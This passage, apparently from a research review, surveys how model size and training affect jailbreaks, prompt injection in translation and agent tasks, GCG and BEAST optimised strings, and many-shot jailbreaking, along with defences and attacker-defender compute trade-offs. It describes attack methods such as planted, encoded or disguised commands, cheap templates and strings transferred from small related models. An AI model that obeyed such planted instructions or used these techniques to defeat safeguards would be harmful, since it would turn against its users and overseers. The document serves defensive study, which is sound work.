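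Together these findings suggest that compliance might first rise and then fall as a model understands more. A model that barely understands a disguised request produces nothing useful. One that understands it better can answer, and one that understands it better still may recognise that it should refuse. But neither the rise nor the fall was measured by comparing models within the same family. The rise comes from comparing generations of commercial models, which differ in much more than capability, and the fall comes from giving a single model more examples.

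### When a failure to understand looks like safety

A disguised attack succeeds only if the model works out what the request means and then answers it:

attack success rate = P(understands) × P(complies, given that it understands).

A low rate can therefore come from either factor. Suppose that three models in a family have the following values, which are invented for illustration:

| Model | Understands the request | Complies once it understands | Attack success rate |
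|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Medium | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Large | 98% | 8% | 8% |

These models get steadily safer in how they treat requests they understand as they grow, but the attack success rate rises more than fourfold before it falls. The small and large models have the same rate for opposite reasons. A researcher who tested only the small and medium models would conclude that capability makes models easier to attack, and one who tested only the medium and large models would conclude that it makes them harder to attack.

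A small model cannot answer a disguised request it does not understand, and this does protect its users. The next, more capable version may understand the request, and it has no better defence against it. Developers often test training methods on small models because the experiments are cheap. A method that seemed to stop disguised attacks on a small model might have contributed nothing, because the model might not have understood the attacks anyway.

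Researchers can tell the two cases apart by recording failures to understand separately from refusals. Alexander Wei and colleagues sorted responses into refusals, answers to the harmful request and unclear cases, which included those where the model had not understood. Sending harmless requests in the same disguise also helps. If the small model in the table answered only 10% of those, the attack's 8% success rate on harmful requests would look much less reassuring. This comparison is rough because the harmless requests may be easier to understand, but it takes little effort.

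Some scoring methods do not separate models that resist an attack from models that cannot handle the prompt. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent, and they kept incoherent answers in the total as if they were safe. Most of the open models that showed no consistent effect had refused or become incoherent. The low scores of the models that refused reflect safety training, but those of the incoherent models may only mean that the models could not handle the prompt.

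Disguising an attack can weaken it if the model struggles to read the disguise. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, planted commands in text that Qwen 2.5 7B was processing. Plainly worded commands succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 62% for commands in altered spelling and 45% for encoded ones. The disguised commands most likely did worse because the model could not always decode them. A more capable model would presumably decode more of them, so it might be easier to attack with disguised commands even if it were no more willing to obey plain ones.

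### Prompt injection and the ability to follow instructions

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model should only process as data, such as an email it has to summarise. Unlike a jailbreak, the attack doesn't have to ask for anything that safety training covers. For example, the model may be right to delete a file when the user asks, but it should not follow the same command when it appears in the email.

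One winning task in McKenzie and colleagues' contest was an early test of how this weakness changes with scale. The model has to repeat or capitalise sentences. It sees several examples and an explicit warning not to follow instructions in the sentences, then receives a sentence that contains a command. The researchers measured the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the correct continuation, so a higher loss is worse.

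The smallest models had a high loss. Loss fell as training compute increased to about 10²¹ operations, then rose in every family. That is very little compute by current standards. By a common rule of thumb, it is enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the smallest models could not do even the basic task, that somewhat larger ones could copy the pattern in the examples, and that the largest began to act on the planted command. In line with this, the families with the highest losses at large scale included models that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained further with human feedback.

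Unlike in many-shot jailbreaking, the examples in this task show the correct behaviour, so a model that simply continued the pattern would resist the attack. The larger models did worse because their ability to follow instructions interfered with what they had learned from the examples, which shows that two abilities that both improve with scale can conflict.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that their measure, the loss, can rise just because a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer it would have given anyway. Suppose one model gives the correct continuation a probability of 10% and a larger model gives it 1%. The loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but both models may fail equally often if each picks its most likely continuation. For the other ten winning tasks, the researchers used a different measure, which let them report how often models chose the right answer.

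### Injection in a translation task

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, used a measure closer to a success rate. They asked models from six families to translate 817 questions between English and four other languages. In the attacked version, each question came with a command to answer it instead of translating it. They counted a response as correct if it ended with a question mark, since a correct translation of a question is also a question.

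Without the attack, larger models generally did better. With it, the results varied:

| Family | Range of sizes | Trend under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT | 350 million to 175 billion | Sharp fall at the largest size when translating from English into German or French |
| Llama 2, no example translation | 7 to 70 billion | Worse with size |
| Llama 2, one example translation | 7 to 70 billion | Better with size, or a slight dip and recovery |
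| Llama 2 Chat | 7 to 70 billion | A dip and recovery |
| T5 and FLAN-T5 | 61 million to 3 billion | No clear trend |

The fall in the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT models resembles the trend in McKenzie and colleagues' task. But the trend reversed in two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which Sun and Miceli-Barone take to be the same size as the largest earlier ones. They suggest that training on code or further instruction tuning caused the reversal. A model that understands instructions better can also be better at working out which of two conflicting instructions to obey.

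The Llama 2 results for prompts without an example have two weaknesses. When translating from English, the models mostly repeated the question in English, which counted as correct because it ended with a question mark. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore accept only the results for translation into English. Larger Llama 2 models also did worse on these prompts when there was no attack, so at least part of the trend may be unrelated to injection.

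A single example translation was enough to remove the decline, because the model learned from it what to do with a question. The ability to learn from examples, which many-shot jailbreaking exploits, can therefore make a model more robust when the prompt's writer supplies good ones.

Sun and Miceli-Barone also report that models answered questions more often when the questions were in English, the language they had seen most of in training, and interpret this as more training data making models easier to distract. Under attack, average accuracy fell from 90% to 63% for translation from German into English and from 73% to 49% in the opposite direction. These were drops of 28 and 25 percentage points, and for French the drop was 19 points in both directions. Familiarity with English made models more likely to answer a question even without the attack, but it did not make the attack more effective.

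### Injection in Qwen models and in agents

A more recent comparison keeps to a single family for most of its range. Yu and colleagues ran 480 artificial prompts on five sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B. They also measured how often each model completed ordinary tasks correctly when nobody was attacking it. The last column divides the attack success rate by that accuracy, as a rough correction for incompetence:

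| Model | Accuracy without attack | Attack success rate | Success rate divided by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 75% | 32.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 27.1% | 27.1% |

The uncorrected success rates rise by 15 points from the smallest Qwen model to the 7B model. After the correction, they no longer rise steadily with size, and the smallest and largest models have almost the same rate. The correction assumes that a model fails at planted commands as often as it fails at ordinary tasks, which may not be true. Still, it shows that the smallest model's low uncorrected success rate could come largely from its inability to carry out the commands.

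The drop from 47.0% at 7B to 42.5% at 14B is also uncertain. With 480 prompts, each rate has a sampling error of four to five points, and the real uncertainty is larger because the prompts reuse 40 commands. Yu and colleagues also had to store the 14B model's weights at lower precision to fit them into memory, which may have changed its behaviour. They conclude that parameter count alone does not explain vulnerability. The 20-point gap between Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are nearly the same size, supports this conclusion.

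That gap almost disappeared in a test with agents. Yu and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with tools while attackers plant commands in the material the agents read. In its workplace-chat tasks, 34.6% of 240 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 32.5% against Llama. A difference between two models on simple prompts may therefore be a poor predictor of how they compare as agents.

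In these agent tests, an attack counts as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal. An agent that obeys a planted command but fails to complete the task gets the same score as one that ignores the command. Suppose two agents each obey planted commands 30% of the time, and the attacker's task takes five steps. If one agent completes each step correctly 60% of the time and the other 95% of the time, the attack succeeds about 2% of the time against the first and 23% against the second. The attack is about ten times as great a risk to the second agent's user, even though both agents obey planted commands equally often.

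Better recognition of planted commands may not be enough to prevent this. Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to distinguish instructions from data. In all six models, including the one with half a billion parameters, a classifier using activations from an early layer did this perfectly, at least on prompts similar to those it had trained on. Classifiers for the 7B and 8B models also did well in a stricter test that ruled out clues from formatting. So even small models contain information about which text they should obey, but they often obey the wrong text. When Yu and colleagues shifted Qwen 2.5 7B's activations along the direction that separated instructions from data, attack success in AgentDojo's chat tasks hardly changed. It was 33.8% with the shift and 34.6% without it.

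Models from different developers treat sources differently. Liu and colleagues placed bad advice either in the assistant's earlier answers or in a tool's output, then asked the model to continue in the same manner. Gemini gave misaligned answers about equally often in both cases. Grok 4.1 did so 35% of the time after bad investment advice in its own earlier answers, but less than 2% of the time when the same advice came from a tool. Grok could clearly follow the pattern, but it largely declined to when the pattern came from a tool.

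## Experiments on model size with optimised attack strings

In an attack with an optimised string, a program adds a short run of tokens, usually gibberish, to the prompt and keeps changing it to make the response the attacker wants more likely. Unlike a many-shot jailbreaking prompt, the string contains no examples, so the model can learn little from it in context. To strengthen the attack, the attacker uses more computation for the search instead of writing a longer prompt.

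This makes the attack a useful comparison. If larger models were easier to attack this way too, better in-context learning could not fully explain the trend in the Claude 2.0 family. If they were harder to attack, the trend would look specific to attacks that teach by example. An automatic search can also apply the same effort to every model, which human attackers can't.

### Human attackers and three model sizes

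Earlier work on model size used human attackers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 crowdworkers to try to get Anthropic's models to say something harmful. The workers made 38,961 attempts on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions. The first was a plain language model with one sample conversation in its prompt, and the second had 14 sample conversations with a helpful and harmless assistant in its prompt. The third drafted 16 responses and showed the workers only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning to earn high ratings from that scoring model.

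According to the scoring model, the reinforcement-trained models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no clear change. The workers' ratings of their own success had no clear trend with size. But reinforcement learning had trained those models to do well on the scoring model, so the larger ones may simply have learned to get better scores from it. The workers' ratings were subjective, and when other people rated the same conversations, agreement was only poor to fair. With three sizes and two measures that gave different results, this is weak evidence that size helps once a model has had safety training.

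The 14 samples of good behaviour gave no noticeable protection. In earlier tests with fixed prompts, the same group had found that such samples made models much less toxic, especially the largest. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than people in conversation.

### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues searched for attack strings automatically and tested many more model sizes. Their main family was Pythia, ten openly available models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text. They also tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

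In most of Howe and colleagues' tests, the model chose between two labels. They fine-tuned models for six such tasks: spotting spam, telling whether an IMDB film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords matched, and finding the longer of two words. An attack succeeded if the model labelled an input correctly without the attack string and wrongly with it.

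This design largely avoids the problem of mistaking incompetence for safety, because it leaves out inputs that the model would have got wrong anyway. Even the smallest Pythia model labelled 98% of the emails and 86% of the reviews correctly. The two conversation tasks were much harder, and no model reached 75% accuracy on either.

Howe and colleagues compared three attacks. The first tried random strings. The second, GCG, used the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the result, so the attacker needed access to the weights. The third, BEAST, built a string token by token without gradients.

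Among Pythia models, the effect of size on GCG's success depended on the task. On film reviews, the success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest model to under 20% against the largest. On spam, it was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, size made no difference. Larger Qwen models were somewhat harder to attack on reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. The other attacks gave similarly mixed results.

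Reward models, which score other models' responses during training, also show no reliable trend with size. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), a reward model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than versions with 1 and 8 billion, and one attack succeeded more often as the models grew.

Size helped most clearly in a seventh task, in which Qwen chat models had to refuse harmful questions. GCG's success fell steadily as the models grew. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had received safety training and larger models learn more from each example of it. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate safety training, because the models in this task also wrote answers instead of choosing labels.

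Another difference could have produced the trend. Before any attack, the smallest chat model refused about 56% of the harmful questions, while the largest refused 98%. Howe and colleagues attacked each model only on questions it had refused. But a model that refuses little more than half of the harmful questions probably refuses many of those by a narrow margin, and even a weak attack could reverse such refusals.

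### How attack success grows with computation

Success rose smoothly as the attacker spent more computation. Howe and colleagues fitted the results with straight lines of the form

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* log *C* + *b*,

where *p* is the attack success rate and *C* is the computation spent on the attack. The odds of success are therefore proportional to *C*^*a*. If *a* is 0.5, an attacker who quadruples the computation doubles the odds, which raises a success rate of 1% to about 2%.

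The slope *a* plays a similar role to the exponent α in many-shot jailbreaking, which was larger in the larger Claude 2.0 models. In Pythia, larger models usually had smaller slopes under GCG, at least on spam, reviews and the two conversation tasks. Size made little difference on passwords and word length. In some cases larger models had larger slopes, as with BEAST on spam.

The worrying trend in many-shot jailbreaking, that larger models were easier to attack, mostly did not appear with searched strings. The two sets of experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, since one used safety-trained assistants and the other used classifiers. But size alone does not seem to make models more responsive to every kind of attack.

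### Adversarial training

Developers can respond to an attack with adversarial training, in which they train a model on attacked inputs paired with the correct response. Howe and colleagues did this in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 inputs, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They strengthened the attack over the rounds because otherwise it would have stopped fooling the model.

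Adversarial training worked well at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same or improved. The training used little compute compared with pretraining. On spam, a GCG attack using 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

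Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more computation overall, because each round takes more computation in a larger model. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated both effects by reanalysing the public data for eight Pythia sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters, with a method registered in advance. The number of training examples needed to bring GCG's success rate on spam below 10% scaled as *N*^(−0.42), where *N* is the number of parameters. The computation needed scaled as *N*^0.60, with a 95% confidence interval for the exponent from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needed about 38% as many examples and four times as much computation.

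Howe and colleagues found that when large models started out more robust, they kept their lead during adversarial training but did not extend it. That lead alone would let them reach a given target in fewer rounds, even if they learned no faster than small models. A head start can likewise reduce the number of shots needed to reach a given target in many-shot jailbreaking.

Howe and colleagues also gave the smallest models 60 rounds of training and the largest five, so that every model used a similar amount of computation. The attack grew stronger over the whole run, so large models faced strong attacks after far fewer rounds. This may have made each round more useful for the large models.

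### Transfer to other attacks

A defender rarely knows which attack will come, so Howe and colleagues also tested their adversarially trained models on attacks that the training had not included:

| Trained against | Tested against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | A longer GCG search | Robustness carried over at every size |
| GCG | BEAST | Robustness carried over at every size |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string shortly before the end | Larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
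| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | No model was reliably robust |
| Random strings | GCG | Small models gained more than large ones, but stayed easy to attack |

Larger models had an advantage when the attack string was moved a short way from its position in training. They had no particular advantage against BEAST, a weaker attack than GCG. Size also did not make up for training on random strings, as Canale found that no Pythia model of any size reached the 10% target against GCG after such training.

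The result for strings at the start of the prompt comes from a single training run per model, because the test took a lot of compute. It still suggests that this kind of robustness can be very narrow, since the attack used the same search on the same task and changed only the position of the string. A prompt containing hundreds of harmful examples looks far less like the training data, so resistance to searched strings is a poor guide to resistance to many-shot jailbreaking, which developers would have to train against separately.

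### The balance between attack and defence

Both sides can buy better results with more computation, so Howe and colleagues compared how much each has to spend. For each Pythia size, they plotted the computation spent on adversarial training along the horizontal axis. The vertical axis was the computation that GCG then needed to succeed 2% of the time. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means

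*A* = *k* *D*^*s*,

where *D* is the defender's computation, *A* is the computation the attacker needs, *s* is the slope, and *k* sets the height of the line. If *s* is 1 and both sides double their spending, the success rate stays at 2%.

All the slopes were below 1, which favours the attacker. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling *D* multiplies *A* by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. An attacker who also doubles their computation then has about 1.4 times the amount needed for a 2% success rate, so the attack succeeds more often. To raise *A* tenfold, the defender must increase *D* a hundredfold. The defender did even worse when the attack differed from the one used in training.

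That calculation holds model size fixed. But the lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, so the same training effort meant the attacker had to put in more effort. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, defenders could win in the long run.

That could happen if *k* in the formula grows in proportion to *N*^*g*. A defender who makes the model ten times as large and also uses ten times as much compute for adversarial training then multiplies *A* by 10^(*g* + *s*). If *s* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.8, the attack needs about 20 times as much compute. The attacker's compute has to grow faster than the defender's whenever *g* + *s* is above 1, even if *s* is below 1 for every individual model.

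Howe and colleagues measure the compute needed to attack one input, whereas adversarial training is done once and protects the model on all inputs. A developer might therefore find the training worthwhile long before an attack on one input takes as much compute as the defence did.

### Testing the extrapolation

Canale's reanalysis gives the argument some support. As model size rose about 340-fold, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the computation the defender needed to hold GCG to 10% success on spam rose about 33-fold. The attacker's computation rose about 340-fold, because the attack took the same number of steps at every size and the computation per step is roughly proportional to model size. The attacker's computation therefore grew by about ten times as much as the defender's. Results were similar for film reviews and passwords but inconclusive for word length.

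The shift depends on larger models needing fewer training examples, a finding that the uneven training schedule could have skewed. Canale warns that the schedule probably inflated the compute figures for small models and so made the exponent of 0.60 too low. The four smallest models had the same schedule, but their exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. Compute also seemed to rise faster among the larger models, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Canale used the same experiments as Howe and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

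The calculation also assumes that attackers search on the model they want to attack, but they can instead search on a small model and reuse the string. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), strings found on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters succeeded about 48% to 61% of the time on that model, depending on the kind of string, and 24% to 30% of the time on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The attack succeeds less often on the larger model, but the attacker doesn't have to pay to use that model during the search. Strings mostly failed to transfer to models from other families, so the small model needs to be closely related to the target.

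Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested how the cost of different attacks changes with size in Qwen 2.5 chat models. They compared GCG with a set of ready-made templates that disguise or reframe a request and require no search. The table gives the success rate within ten attempts or search steps, and the computation, in trillions of operations, that brought each attack to 50%:

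| Model size | GCG success | GCG computation | Template success | Template computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 20 | 99% | 8 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 174 | 98% | 13 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 400 | 94% | 23 |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute, but most of that increase comes from running a model about 15 times as large at every step. The success rates are better evidence that the search itself was less effective against larger models. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) likewise reports that a related search succeeded less often against larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family.

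Model size gave hardly any protection against the templates. An attacker can choose whichever working method takes the least computation, and the templates needed about a seventeenth as much as GCG against the 7-billion-parameter model. Many-shot jailbreaking also needs no search once the attacker has the examples, although the model has to process a long prompt. Calculating the balance between attacker and defender from GCG alone could therefore make the defender's position look much better than it is.

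Safety training did not always help against optimised strings either. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had extra reinforcement learning for safety. The success rate of prompts rewritten by another language model fell from 98% on the original to 75% on the version with extra training, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. They attribute the rise to the training data, which contained attacks in natural language and nothing like GCG's strings.

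They also tested successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The templates succeeded 50% of the time after fine-tuning, 67% after training on preferences, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. This change is far larger than the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models, even though the model's size stayed the same. The benefit of size that Howe and colleagues saw on the refusal task may therefore depend on which safety training a developer uses and what training follows it.

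Adversarial training that needs less computation would help defenders. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked with classifiers like those of Howe and colleagues and cut the computation per training step by an average of 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness. A saving of the same proportion at every budget moves the defender's line to the left without making it steeper. With a slope of 0.5, a defender who used the whole saving for more training would increase the computation an attacker needs by about 19%, before allowing for the lost robustness.

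Attackers may also improve as models do. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) used language models to attack other language models, and found that the capability gap between attacker and target predicted how often the attacks succeeded. A more capable target was harder for a given attacker to jailbreak, but an attacker can close the gap by switching to a more capable model. GCG is a fixed procedure that gains only from more computation, so experiments with it don't measure this kind of progress.

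In computer vision, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. But *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan et al., 2023) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) predicted that robustness on a benchmark of small images would level off near 90%.

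If language models levelled off in a similar way, the lines in the plot by Howe and colleagues would stop moving in the defender's favour. Such a change could easily begin without showing up in their data. The largest model they trained adversarially had 11.6 billion parameters and went through only five rounds of that training, so they have the least evidence at the upper end of the range, which is where they extrapolate from.

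## Experiments on making models resist in-context attacks

Howe and colleagues judged adversarial training by how much more computation an attacker then needed. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker pays in examples, and the power law shows how a defence can raise that price. If *K* is zero, bringing the negative log-likelihood down to a value *t* takes

*n* = (*C*/*t*)^(1/α)

examples. A defence that doubles *C* multiplies this number by 16 if the exponent α is 0.25, but only by 4 if α is 0.5. A defence that halves α squares the number, so an attack that took 100 examples would take 10,000, which is more than a million-token window usually holds.

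Raising the intercept therefore protects a model less if its exponent is large. If larger models have larger exponents, as in the Claude 2.0 family, developers would have to raise the intercept further in each generation to keep the length of a successful attack the same.

### Training that moved only the intercept

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law during ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose, so harmful answers became less likely in short prompts, but the exponent did not fall. *K* did not change significantly either, so the training set no new limit on the attack's success. Reinforcement learning can also sharpen or flatten all of a model's probabilities, which might raise the intercept without making the model safer. The researchers imitated this effect on Claude 2.0, and it moved the intercept much less than reinforcement learning had.

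They then trained models on the attack itself. Each fine-tuning prompt contained 1 to 10 examples, in every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and ended with a harmless answer. Fine-tuning on about a billion tokens raised the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged in tests with up to 30 examples. Reinforcement learning on attacks of up to 10 examples gave the same result in a smaller Claude 2.0 model.

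After the fine-tuning, the model still learned from harmful examples, but harmless examples no longer made good answers more likely. Anil and colleagues take this to mean that the model could already give good answers, so the examples added nothing. In that case, the training did not impair useful in-context learning. But a model that had learned to ignore harmless examples would produce the same result.

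A higher intercept may be enough to protect a model with a short context window. Anil and colleagues doubt this solution will last, because an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining the examples with another jailbreak.

### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 prompts. Some were attacks with 8 to 65 examples, and each attack ended in a refusal or a polite answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks, meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

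They also tested a defence that works on the prompt. The software that runs a model can strip the official user and assistant labels from a user's text, which forces the attacker to make up new ones. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with 48 examples (28 for harmful requests C), according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Test set | Original model | Fine-tuned | Original, labels stripped | Fine-tuned, labels stripped |
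|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests A | 44% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful requests B | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests C | 21% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 0% | 73% | 1% |

Sets B and C came from sources not used in training, so the model had not just memorised its training attacks. The slopes also flattened, which Ackerman and Panickssery measured as the change in the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood each time the number of examples doubles. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001. For sets B and C, it ended slightly above zero, so adding examples made the harmful answers a little less likely.

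For set A, however, the slope was still −0.011 after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the model would start giving harmful answers to these requests at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the window they used, but only about 3% of a million-token window. Their training greatly weakened the attack, but a long enough prompt might still succeed.

### Why the two results differ

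The length of the training prompts may explain part of the difference between the two results, but not all of it. Ackerman and Panickssery tested prompts no longer than the ones they had trained on, whereas Anil and colleagues tested prompts up to three times as long as any in their training. A model that had learned to refuse only after familiar numbers of examples would pass the first test and fail the second. But if this were the whole explanation, the curves for the Claude models should have been flat up to 10 examples and steep only after that, whereas the exponent hardly changed.

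Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their model's generalisation to the variety of its training data. Half of the training attacks used made-up labels, and without these the model did not generalise beyond its training set. A model that has seen the attack under many labels may learn to recognise the pattern instead of one particular format.

The amount of training is an unlikely explanation. Four thousand prompts that fit in an 8,192-token window contain at most 33 million tokens, about a thirtieth of what Anil and colleagues used. The different measures probably don't explain it either. Averaging the negative log-likelihood per token divides it by the length of the answer, which shifts a curve on logarithmic axes but doesn't change its slope.

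The choice of model could matter more. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking, so it may have needed only a little extra training. Llama 3.1 8B is also fairly weak, and Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it resisted attacks with made-up labels partly because it could not interpret them. On Claude 2.0, changing the labels had slightly strengthened the attack. Stripping labels may therefore do very little to protect a more capable model, even if it protects a small one well.

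The window was too short to show what happens with hundreds of examples. Ackerman and Panickssery note that the slopes measured on larger models did not change at those lengths, and suggest that training on longer attacks would help if this model's slope did. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a longer test is feasible. Separating the explanations would require comparing models of several sizes, trained on short or long attacks and with fixed or varied labels.

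### What the training cost

The fine-tuned Llama model kept most of its other abilities. It refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, and it refused harmful ones at least as often as before. It also did as well as the original model at labeling digits as odd or even, a task set up so that a model can learn it only from examples. This is a fairly easy test of in-context learning, because the training data included other tasks with number sequences.

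On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the fine-tuned model scored 7.73 and the original 7.85, a difference within the margin of error. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their replies in long ordinary conversations, it preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the style had changed but saw no inappropriate answers, and they think more varied training conversations would fix the problem.

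Two other approaches were less practical. Activation steering either failed to stop the attack or disrupted ordinary use of the prompt. Training the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful messages as well as the final refusal flattened the slopes very well, but Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned this method because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour.

### Meta's training against 256 examples

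*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its own models, describes a similar defence. Meta fine-tuned the models on conversations in which the assistant behaves safely despite unsafe examples earlier in the prompt. According to the report, this neutralised attacks that used 256 examples, with little or no effect on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness.

If so, the defence held at more than five times the length that Ackerman and Panickssery tested. But the published comparisons mainly cover the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, and use internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat. The many-shot test contains no harmless requests, so it cannot detect false refusals in long prompts of that kind. Meta reports how often the model gave unsafe answers but not how the probability of such answers changed, so a low rate at 256 examples could come from a flat slope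 or just from a very high intercept.

Tests of Llama 3.1 8B by outside researchers are less encouraging. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the attack succeeded 44% of the time with 48 examples, and Ma and colleagues found that it succeeded 45% of the time with 64. Meta's training may have protected the small model less than the large one, or it may work mainly against attacks that resemble Meta's own.

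*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's smaller models needed a larger share of safety data and were harder to train to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Larger models were better at telling the two apart. This is some evidence that safety fine-tuning works better on larger models, but it does not concern many-shot attacks. Kim and colleagues found the 70B model far easier to attack than the smaller Llama models when prompts were near the full length of the context window.

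### Text added to the prompt

Developers can also add protective text to a prompt. Anil and colleagues tested two versions of this defence on Claude 2.0 with 256 harmful questions. Without a defence, an attack prompt containing 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. Placing 20 harmful questions with refusals before the prompt reduced this only to 54%, but placing a written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. The warning also kept the success rate low for attacks with fewer examples.

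The paper's main text attributes these figures to requests about deception, while the appendix describes questions from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because the 61% is close to the four-category average at that length (about 59%) and well below the 73% for deception.

The position of the added text may explain why the warning worked so much better. Chen and colleagues tested a defence that adds one fixed example of a harmful request being refused to the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without the defence, 58.0% with the example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the final request. In the Claude 2.0 test, the 20 refusals were all at the start, while the warning also appeared at the end.

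With the refusal at the end, success rates on HarmBench were similar for all four models in the main test:

| Model | No defence | One refusal added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

Chen and colleagues label these as results for 32 examples, but in their test of different numbers of examples, 63.5% is Llama's rate at 64, and Qwen's rate rises from 22.0% at 32 to 39.5% at 256. The improvement at 32 examples may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

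With the defence in place, the attack's success rate stayed at or below about 4% on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the attack grew from 32 to 256 examples. This suggests that the added refusal does more than raise the intercept, although success rates alone are not enough to show that the exponent fell.

This result is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory behind the defence. Chen and colleagues argue that harmful examples shift the model's activations in one direction and the refusal shifts them back. If every new example added to the harmful shift, a single refusal would eventually be too weak to reverse it. So either the harmful shift levels off, or text just before the response has much more effect than earlier text.

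The defence had small side effects. On XSTest, a test of false refusals, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 9.2% of harmless prompts with the defence and 9.0% without it. MUSE, a defence that fine-tunes the model, raised the false refusal rate to 28.0% and still let 25.0% of the attacks through. The added refusal lowered the average score on seven benchmarks of ordinary ability from 33.9 to 33.6 and took about 0.05 seconds per response. Two of the benchmarks used long documents, but none was designed to measure how well the model learns a task from many examples.

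This defence relies on in-context learning, since the model has to follow the example of the added refusal. Greater capability could therefore help the defender as well as the attacker. The experiment does not clearly show either effect, because the four models differ in much more than capability and ended up with nearly the same success rate.

### More reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can let them do this for longer without retraining them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking. OpenAI had not trained the models to resist the attack.

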